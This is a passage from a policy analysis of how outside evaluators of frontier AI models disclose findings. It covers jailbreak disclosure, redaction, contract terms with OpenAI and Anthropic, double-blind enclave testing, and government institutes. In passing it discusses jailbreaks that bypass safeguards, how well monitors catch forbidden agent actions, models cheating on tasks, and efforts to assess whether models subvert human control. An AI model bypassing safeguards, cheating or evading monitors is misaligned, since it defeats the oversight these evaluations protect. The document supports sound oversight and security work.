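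Weaknesses in the model itself can last much longer. A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers keep finding new ones. A model's behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers adjusted during training, so there is no single faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model to refuse the reported request or add a filter that blocks it, but a different wording may still work. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every system it tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

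A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, and if it does, a fix by one company leaves the others exposed. If people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot fix the copies they already have.

A 90-day deadline therefore doesn't suit some model weaknesses. Publishing the technique on day 90 could help people misuse the model for as long as it remains in use. But if the whole finding stays secret until the developer solves the problem, it could stay secret forever. A sensible compromise would be for the evaluator to publish on day 90 which models have the weakness, how serious it is and what the developer has done about it. The evaluator would withhold the technique and reconsider that decision at set intervals.

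Researchers without a contract may have nowhere to report a weakness. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's cyber security agency and AI Security Institute have suggested programmes that reward people for reporting bypasses of AI safeguards could help.

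### Reporting dangerous help without repeating it

An evaluator can warn that a model gives dangerous help with biology or hacking without publishing any of that help. Readers mainly need to know what ability the evaluator tested, how many questions it asked, how the model and human experts scored, and what score would be worrying, none of which would help anyone make a weapon.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Their sample text shows how much an evaluator can safely publish. The evaluator in the sample decides before testing that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill in solving laboratory problems. A higher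 score would require more tests. Readers can compare the model's score with a threshold that the evaluator could not adjust afterwards.

STREAM also asks for at least one example question and answer from each test. The evaluator can black out the dangerous parts as long as readers can see how complex the task is. If developers leave out other hazardous details, they should give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers still have to trust the independent body, but they don't have to rely only on the developer.

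The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test or a dangerous model, although readers would be more likely to notice.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published that spring, before the standard existed. None of the reports included an example question. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning.

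Developers also left out useful information that was not hazardous. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its earlier o1 model, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a harder version that requires all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. This is not evidence of concealment, because OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But a sentence explaining that the easier format might hide an improvement would have helped readers without helping attackers.

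In 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute gave similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED). It recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. It advises evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets, techniques for defeating safeguards, and test questions that could leak into training data. Instead of sharing a dangerous dataset, they should explain how they created and checked it, and possibly include made-up examples.

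Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should keep from the public all features of a test that could assist malicious actors. This is too broad, because almost any news of a weakness could help them a little, if only by showing them where to look. It would be better to consider how much each detail would add to what an attacker could already find out easily, and whether readers could understand the finding without it.

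### Keeping test questions out of training data

Developers train models on text that comes largely from the internet. If an evaluator publishes its questions and answers, a later model may learn them during training and score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. Contamination is especially misleading in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the model may have learned to refuse only the published ones.

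Evaluators can add a distinctive string of characters to published test data to make the data easier to detect in a training set, but this does not stop anyone from training on it. Keeping some questions private gives stronger protection. The AILuminate safety test has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*.

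Keeping some questions private also helps reveal contamination. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 70% on equally difficult private ones, it was probably trained on the public questions or something very similar. The Canadian institute warns that evaluators may need to withhold a large share of questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate more training material.

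Private questions make it harder for outsiders to repeat a test. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. With a different set of similar questions, its score could plausibly fall anywhere between 74% and 89%. A second evaluator who gets 76% with new questions therefore cannot tell whether the first evaluator made a mistake. An independent organisation could solve this by holding the original questions and rerunning them on request. Evaluators could also publish old questions once they stop using them. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example gives readers valuable insight while preserving many of the benefits of a private test.

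### A test that neither side can read

Evaluators cannot easily keep test questions private from the developer they are testing, because they normally send the questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. Contracts can forbid this, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply. The developer could instead give the evaluator its model, but that would create security and commercial risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report supported by Google, lists model theft and stolen login credentials among the dangers of giving outsiders access.

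In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as a way to avoid this choice. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small enough to run on a single specialised chip. The test took place in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it.

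Google supplied the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the code that runs it. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, supplied AILuminate prompts that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, the non-profit that developed the software coordinating the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

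In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the enclave first produces a signed record of the software it is running. Each side checks the record, then encrypts and uploads its confidential material. The code runs only after both sides approve it. If one side wants to hide part of its code, the software can restrict the hidden part to approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave.

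The pilot still required the evaluators to trust several things:

- The cloud provider and the chip manufacturers must not work together to break the protection. In this case the cloud provider was Google, the company whose model was being tested.
- The chips' lowest-level software is closed, so outsiders cannot inspect it.
- The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, or restrict all of it to approved functions. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.
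- Google's own services signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running.

The pilot therefore protected the prompts better than a contract alone would have, but the evaluators still depended on Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. An independent cloud provider and independent verification would reduce this dependence. Larger models would also need many connected chips, a setup the pilot did not test.

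Secure hardware protects what goes into an evaluation, but the two sides still need a contract that says who may publish the results. They choose beforehand whether one or both will receive the output. Without a contract, a developer could keep the bad results private and announce the good ones. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which an AI company tested 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking site and published only the best score. Hiding the prompts also makes it harder for a developer to dispute or fix a failure, so the evaluator may have to share some details afterwards.

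### Redacting a report with 40 findings

In an invented example, an evaluator reports 40 findings about an AI model and the system that monitors it. Twelve are unfavourable. The contract allows the evaluator to withhold details only if publishing them would expose an unfixed flaw, spread hazardous knowledge or spoil a test.

| Treatment | Number of findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published in full | 24 | The model refused 480 of 500 requests for help with fraud |
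| Figures given as ranges | 8 | The monitors caught between 70% and 80% of forbidden actions |
| Conclusion only | 5 | The model gave dangerous help with biology; the report omits the prompts and answers |
| Delayed 90 days but counted at once | 3 | The report states that the evaluator found an unfixed flaw and will publish details by a given date |

On the first day, readers learn the conclusions of 37 findings and know that three more are coming. After 90 days they have all 40 conclusions, even if the evaluator still has to withhold a technique that works against the model.

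An exact detection rate might help an attacker work out how often to try, which is a reason to publish a range instead. But the range should still show whether the company kept any promise it made about that rate. If the company had promised to catch at least 75% of forbidden actions, a range of 70% to 80% would conceal whether it had done so, while a range of 70% to just under 75% would show that it had not.

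Now suppose the contract lets the company remove any non-public fact. The evaluator learned most of its facts through confidential access, so 30 of the 40 findings depend on non-public facts, including all 12 unfavourable ones. The company removes those 12, and readers see 28 favourable findings with no sign that anything is missing. Under the narrower rule, even if all three delayed findings were unfavourable, readers would see the other nine unfavourable findings on the first day.

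The company might allow deeper access in return for the broader right, but the public could not check whether the company fixed the problems the evaluator found.

### Settling disputes and marking redactions

The company and the evaluator will sometimes disagree about whether a detail is dangerous. The company should not make the final decision, because it benefits from hiding failures. The evaluator is less likely to hide them but may misjudge a hazard outside its expertise. It also cannot take back dangerous information once it has published it. Existing contracts differ on who makes the final decision.

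It would be better for both sides to name an independent reviewer before the evaluation begins. The reviewer would need relevant expertise, for instance in virology, and would decide only whether publishing the passage would be dangerous, not whether the finding was fair to the company. The reviewer would have a fixed period, such as 14 days, to decide. In the meantime the passage would stay private, but the report would still count the finding. A government AI institute could do this, especially if its staff already handle classified reviews. But a government may have its own reasons for secrecy, such as wanting to exploit a flaw, so a panel that includes outside experts would be safer.

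The published report should mark each redaction where it occurs. A note might read: "Exact detection rate withheld at the company's request because it could help attackers. The evaluator agreed. The range supports the same conclusion." The evaluator should also be free to write that it disagreed, or that the missing detail would change a reader's view. If a specific note would reveal too much, the evaluator could instead publish the number of redactions and the general reason for each.

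## Publication terms in contracts to evaluate frontier models

An evaluator can mark a redaction only if its contract allows it to reveal that something is missing. Evaluators of frontier models usually get non-public access by signing an agreement with the developer, so the two sides settle, before testing starts, much of what the public will learn. The full contracts are rarely public, but evaluators, companies and reporters have disclosed many of their terms.

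### What counts as confidential

How a contract defines confidential information can determine the outcome of most later disputes. A standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers nearly everything one party learns from the other, usually with exceptions for information already public or independently obtained by the recipient. This works well for two companies discussing a merger but badly for an evaluator, because most of what an evaluator learns comes from the developer.

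Suppose an evaluator gives an unreleased model 100 tasks and the model cheats on 30 of them. The evaluator designed the tasks and counted the results, but it needed access to the developer's model. Under a broad definition of the developer's confidential information, the 30% figure is confidential. A narrower definition would cover only what the developer hands over, such as the model's size or its monitoring code, so the evaluator could publish its own results.

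Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the contract defines confidential information broadly, the developer can block publication of almost any finding, even though the contract gives it no right to approve reports.

### Reviewing the draft

Developers usually get to read a draft before publication so they can correct mistakes, point out confidential information and prepare a response. The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had one week to review the draft.

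OpenAI's principles for outside assessments, published in September 2026, would also give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. These terms are reasonable for a flaw that an attacker or a misbehaving AI agent could exploit. They make less sense for a finding that a company misdescribed its safeguards, since keeping that quiet protects only the company. A contract could set a fixed period for comments and allow a longer delay only for exploitable flaws.

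A developer's comments can change a report even if the evaluator is free to ignore them. After OpenAI read the report on the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They disclosed the edits and stood by their findings. The edits may have improved the report, but readers cannot judge this without seeing the draft. Evaluators could publish the developer's main comments and the changes they made in response.

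### Approving facts and approving the report

If a contract requires the developer's approval to publish a report, the developer can block any part of it, including the evaluator's opinions. The developer has less power if the contract requires approval only for non-public facts, as it did for the companies in the Frontier Risk Report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

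Suppose an evaluator wants to write, "The company's monitors check 60% of agents' actions, so we think an agent could do harm unnoticed." If the contract requires the company's approval only for facts, the company can remove the 60% figure, but the evaluator can still publish its opinion and support it with public evidence. If the contract requires approval for the whole text, the company can also remove the opinion or block publication entirely.

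The difference is smaller when almost all the evidence is non-public, as in an investigation of an internal incident. An evaluator could then keep its conclusion but have little left to support it, so several recent proposals, including Amodei's, would prohibit a developer from redacting a finding because it is unfavourable. This rule is hard to enforce because the developer can nearly always give another reason for the redaction. It would work better if the developer had to explain each redaction to the evaluator and someone independent could settle disagreements.

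Evaluators have even less control when their results appear in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI has included findings from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes in its system cards. In a survey by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers needed its approval to publish results obtained before a model's release, and that it had the final say over what went into the card. A system card therefore contains the results the developer was willing to publish, which may not be everything the evaluator found.

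### Withdrawal and notice of redactions

A company with the right to approve the whole report doesn't need an exit clause like the one in METR's pilot, because it can refuse approval. In either case, readers can conclude little from the lack of published findings.

Agreements also differ in what the evaluator may tell readers about redactions:

- In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that it had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted this. It decided for itself what was important. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without triggering a notice.
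- In a review of OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted.
- Apollo's agreement with OpenAI of November 2026 lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Apollo's terms are the most useful to readers because they let Apollo say when a missing passage changes its conclusion and when its absence gives readers less reason to accept that conclusion. An evaluator might honestly believe that a missing passage doesn't change its conclusion, even though readers who can't see the passage have much less reason to accept that conclusion.

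### Retaliation and court orders

A developer that dislikes a report can end the evaluator's access, sue the evaluator, or hire a different one next time. A contract can forbid the developer from cutting off access midway or suing over findings published in good faith. It is much harder to require the developer to hire the same evaluator again.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood acknowledged worrying that a harsh Hugging Face report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and said this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it. A clause against retaliation would not have removed this concern, because it extended to other developers as well as OpenAI.

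Contracts also need to cover what happens if a court or regulator demands a confidential report. The evaluator must typically warn the developer promptly where the law allows, give it a chance to object, and hand over only what the law requires. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on such procedures in advance. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Private evaluations of OpenAI's safeguards could be valuable evidence in such a case. A developer that foresees this may ask evaluators to write less down, so it would help if the contract specified what the private report must contain at a minimum.

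### How real engagements compare

METR's work since 2025 shows how much the terms can vary, even between the same two organisations.

| Engagement | Evaluator's access | What the developer could remove | Could it withdraw silently? | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | The model before release, including its reasoning traces | Anything, because OpenAI had to approve the text | In effect, by refusing approval | METR's findings, and that OpenAI had approved the text |
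| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Anthropic's written assessment of its own risks | Anthropic controlled its own report; its rights over METR's review are unclear | Unclear | Anthropic's argument and where METR disagreed |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models, raw chains of thought and non-public information from four companies | Non-public facts about itself, but not METR's conclusions | Yes, until it approved the use of its information | METR's findings, the exit clause and the limits on disclosure |
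| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face report, August 2026 | Six days at OpenAI, with transcripts but no way to query the model | Non-public information | Unclear | Detailed findings, that OpenAI had redacted information, and that its comments led to edits |

METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written and published, so readers could compare the company's argument with METR's objections. A private report followed by a corrected public one would have hidden the disagreement. But a reviewer of a company's own report mostly answers the questions that the company chose to ask, so such a review is a poor substitute for an investigation.

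The improvement METR reported in May did not extend to all its work. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA, with access to the model's raw chain of thought and a version without its usual guardrails. OpenAI's communications and legal staff again had to approve METR's post. METR attributed these terms to the sensitive information it had received. Legal staff may well need to check a text for trade secrets, but it is less clear why a communications team needs to approve an independent evaluation.

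While METR and Redwood were investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they each also sent one researcher to review the company's monitoring system under a quite different arrangement. Between July 21 and August 11, the researchers could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In that summary, published on October 22, they reported finding several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

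The Hugging Face report was much more detailed, perhaps because the attack was already public and OpenAI was under pressure to explain it. The monitoring review covered weaknesses that nobody outside the company knew about, some of which attackers might have exploited. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions.

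### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

In September, Amodei announced that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did the same. He said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control" by the company. On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI later added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

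OpenAI set out its position more fully on September 22. It wanted assessors to be able to reach their own conclusions about its safeguards. It also wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, and assessors to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Developers would be able to protect sensitive information. These principles are compatible with editorial independence, but they do not specify who decides what is sensitive.

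In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for broad access, independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation. They also said an embedded evaluator should not have other significant business with the company it assesses, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

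Anthropic's first choice of evaluator appears to conflict with that last condition. In September it picked Accenture, and Faculty, the part of Accenture that specialises in AI, will lead the evaluation. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation contract if it offended Anthropic, though Faculty may well do careful work. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, "so independence and transparency are critical". Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

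In October, Reuters reported on private talks that seemed rather different from the September promises. Two people with knowledge of the talks said that on October 5 both companies were still pressing for strict control over evaluators' publications. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person familiar with them.

Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked and built a relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

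The sources were anonymous and the talks were changing quickly, so the account does not prove that either company broke its promise. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it would have the right to approve some reports. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement, unless he meant only established evaluators. If Anthropic treats Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, Faculty would have less freedom than Amodei described.

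### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. thezvi writes that they were dismissed ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. People dispute whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them, and outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared.

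One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week of the dismissal, external auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised much more. Balesni asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening and got no good answer. This account is consistent with the limits on access that OpenAI and its assessors later disclosed, though people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly.

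Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs over information shared with outsiders are likely to be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A company could reduce this effect by telling staff exactly what they may discuss and promising not to punish them for it. An evaluator should want both commitments in its contract because it usually cannot protect the employees itself.

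### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord on AI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and delaying publication so that it can respond to findings. The four assessors received different assignments:

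- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed scope, which is narrower than the one it had proposed. A second assessment, of monitoring, depends on further talks.
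- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public. The two sides hope to follow this with a longer assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo disclosed the most about its terms. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But it may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. Withholding information can matter more than redacting it, because Apollo cannot assess evidence it never receives.

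OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this agreement as an essential part of the pilot. The right lets an evaluator that cannot publish a fact at least warn readers that its conclusion rests on less evidence than it wanted.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a team had switched off a safety check for a week, Apollo could look for records of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

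The rule has some merit, since an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story. But asking for confirmation also tells OpenAI that someone has talked, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who. Apollo would do better to look for records first, which it can do only if it has access to the relevant ones.

### Criticism of the November terms

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

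Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. According to thezvi, none of the four assignments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap, because even an evaluator with complete editorial control cannot publish findings about a question outside its scope.

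OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The November terms fall well short of "employee-like access", but they let outsiders examine training runs and unreleased models, which earlier evaluators rarely could.

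EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the dispute continued into December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, so its account deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Apollo's right to discuss the limits on its work has already been useful, because readers learned about the problem months before they could expect the final reports.

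### The developers' case for review

Developers have good reasons to worry about evaluators embedded in their companies, who may see unreleased models, source code and research plans, sometimes by accident. A rival could gain a great deal from this information, and a leak could not be undone. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch embedded teams and preventing evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

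Evaluators can also make mistakes, including ones that a developer's staff would catch and an outsider would miss. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, later wrote that the output of the AI agents they used for analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A false alarm could be very costly for Anthropic or OpenAI, which may both be preparing to go public. New evaluators have no track record, so a developer has more reason to check their work.

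These arguments justify strong controls on information and a right to comment on drafts, but they do much less to justify a right to approve reports. An evaluator could pass secrets to a rival without a public report. Supervision and restrictions on moving to a competitor address that risk directly. In the summer monitoring review, OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site, where they used company devices that never left the premises. A developer that finds a mistake can ask for a correction and, if the evaluator refuses, publish a reply.

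Anthropic's argument about new evaluators is the most persuasive case for a temporary approval right. But new evaluators are also the least able to resist pressure, because they have no established reputation and may badly need the work. If a developer insists on approving their first reports, the contract should limit the grounds for refusal, set an end date and require those reports to disclose the approval right.

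If a ban on working inside two companies at once applied to organisations and not only to individual staff, it would also make reports that cover several developers, like METR's in May, much harder to produce. Cooling-off periods for individuals would protect secrets with less damage to the small supply of evaluators.

### Proposed standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. The forum later endorsed embedded assessments and outlined some minimum conditions for them. A shared standard makes it harder for a developer to find an evaluator that will accept weaker terms, if most evaluators follow it.

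Evaluators may accept contracts that fall short of a standard for publication terms. Apollo accepted OpenAI's pilot although it thought the terms were inadequate. This was probably reasonable, since refusing would have left the public with no findings. Evaluators could still make the standard useful by listing in every report which of its conditions the developer met. Readers could then see whether terms were improving, and developers would have some incentive to match their rivals.

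Charnock and colleagues, in a proposal mainly from the research organisation GovAI, want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. They would give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and require the developer to explain any refusal. The developer would see each draft and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. The developer would then publish its own report on which recommendations it would adopt and how.

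A quarterly schedule helps keep reports current, because developers change their systems quickly and a report on last winter's safeguards may be a poor guide to this summer's. A fixed date also makes it much harder to withdraw silently, because readers will notice a missing report. The main drawback is the staff time required. METR's four-company report took about nine weeks to appear after the assessment window closed, and an evaluator with a few staff might struggle to produce something comparable every three months. It could publish a shorter update in most quarters and a full report once a year, as long as each update covered new findings and unresolved recommendations.

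In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose split reports, in which the auditor's conclusions are published and the full text stays confidential. This could make companies more willing to share information. It could also let auditors reach conclusions that depend on evidence they can't publish, for instance about a safeguard that works only while attackers don't know the details.

The two proposals agree that developers should not decide what an evaluator concludes. They differ mainly over publishing evidence that is commercially sensitive but would not help an attacker, such as how often a company's monitors miss forbidden actions. Brundage and colleagues can leave more of these decisions to the auditor because they also propose an outside body to check auditors' work. No such body existed for frontier AI in late 2026, so Charnock and colleagues' approach is better for now.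 If regulators or an accrediting body gained access to the private reports, shorter public ones would be easier to justify.

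## Government evaluations of frontier models

A government body could read confidential evaluations on the public's behalf, as Spain's CCN does when it certifies security products. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart themselves test frontier models, often before release. But neither certifies models, and both need developers' permission to test unreleased ones.

### How AISI tests an unreleased model

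AISI belongs to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No law entitles it to a developer's unreleased model, so it has to reach agreements with companies. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the model arrives, staff design the tests and draft the outline of the report, including the kinds of claims they expect to make.
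2. The developer provides access. AISI wants the version planned for release and another that does not refuse harmful requests. It also wants guarantees that the developer will not log its prompts.
3. Staff work in named groups that see only what they need. They use one code name for the company and another for the test.
4. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Worrying results lead to one or two weeks of manual testing and, if necessary, to attacks by experts or trials with human users, which can take several more weeks.
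5. AISI reports to the developer before release, so the company can still strengthen its safeguards.

The account includes no rule for what AISI then tells the public. AISI wanted to share enough with developers for them to trust the results and act on them, without revealing its full methods. It was also still working out how to tell developers about findings that might affect national security.

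AISI was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the one planned for release. This would give it more time, but any published result would need to make clear which version AISI had tested.

### What the two institutes publish

AISI has published findings about groups of models, such as its conclusion in 2025 that every system it tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The public can learn about the risks of frontier models in general from such findings, but they do not help a hospital choose between two models. Some of the institutes' findings on individual models appear in developers' system cards, where the developer may have final control over what is published.

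The American institute, which is part of NIST, also relies on voluntary agreements. It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The companies agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails.

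CAISI has also published results. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the centre compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other models on nine public benchmarks and an internal programming test. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praises the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. DeepSeek usually lets anyone download its models, so CAISI had little risk of losing access by publishing. An American developer that disliked a published result could end its agreement with CAISI.

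In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order came amid concern that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Later that month, US Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI had not resumed public reports by November, according to an Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

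CAISI still publishes guidance on methods, but not its findings about how dangerous the latest American models are. In October it issued ten voluntary practices, written with two security agencies, for handling incidents during AI training and testing (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). In November it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

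Scale AI, one of CAISI's private partners, has been able to disclose more. It worked with the centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. The best were about 67% accurate, and models usually answered questions even when they recognised the possible danger. Scale kept the test data private, so it could publish the results without compromising the test.

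CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money, which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and it has no permanent director. If results stay private, outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether political pressure has changed them.

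### The unpublished US framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a separate process for reviewing advanced models. The National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, leads work on classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The results determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

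Thirty days may be too short for the most thorough tests. At AISI's pace, automated and manual testing could take four weeks before expert attacks or human trials began.

The order also called for a written framework for how developers would take part. A White House official said the administration had finished it by the August 1 deadline. On August 4, officials went over the framework with invited companies and told them it would stay private. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the invited companies, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) adds that Nvidia staff took part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on an earlier draft.

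The framework's expected contents are known in outline from the order and from press reports:

- A way for developers to find out whether the government considers a model covered.
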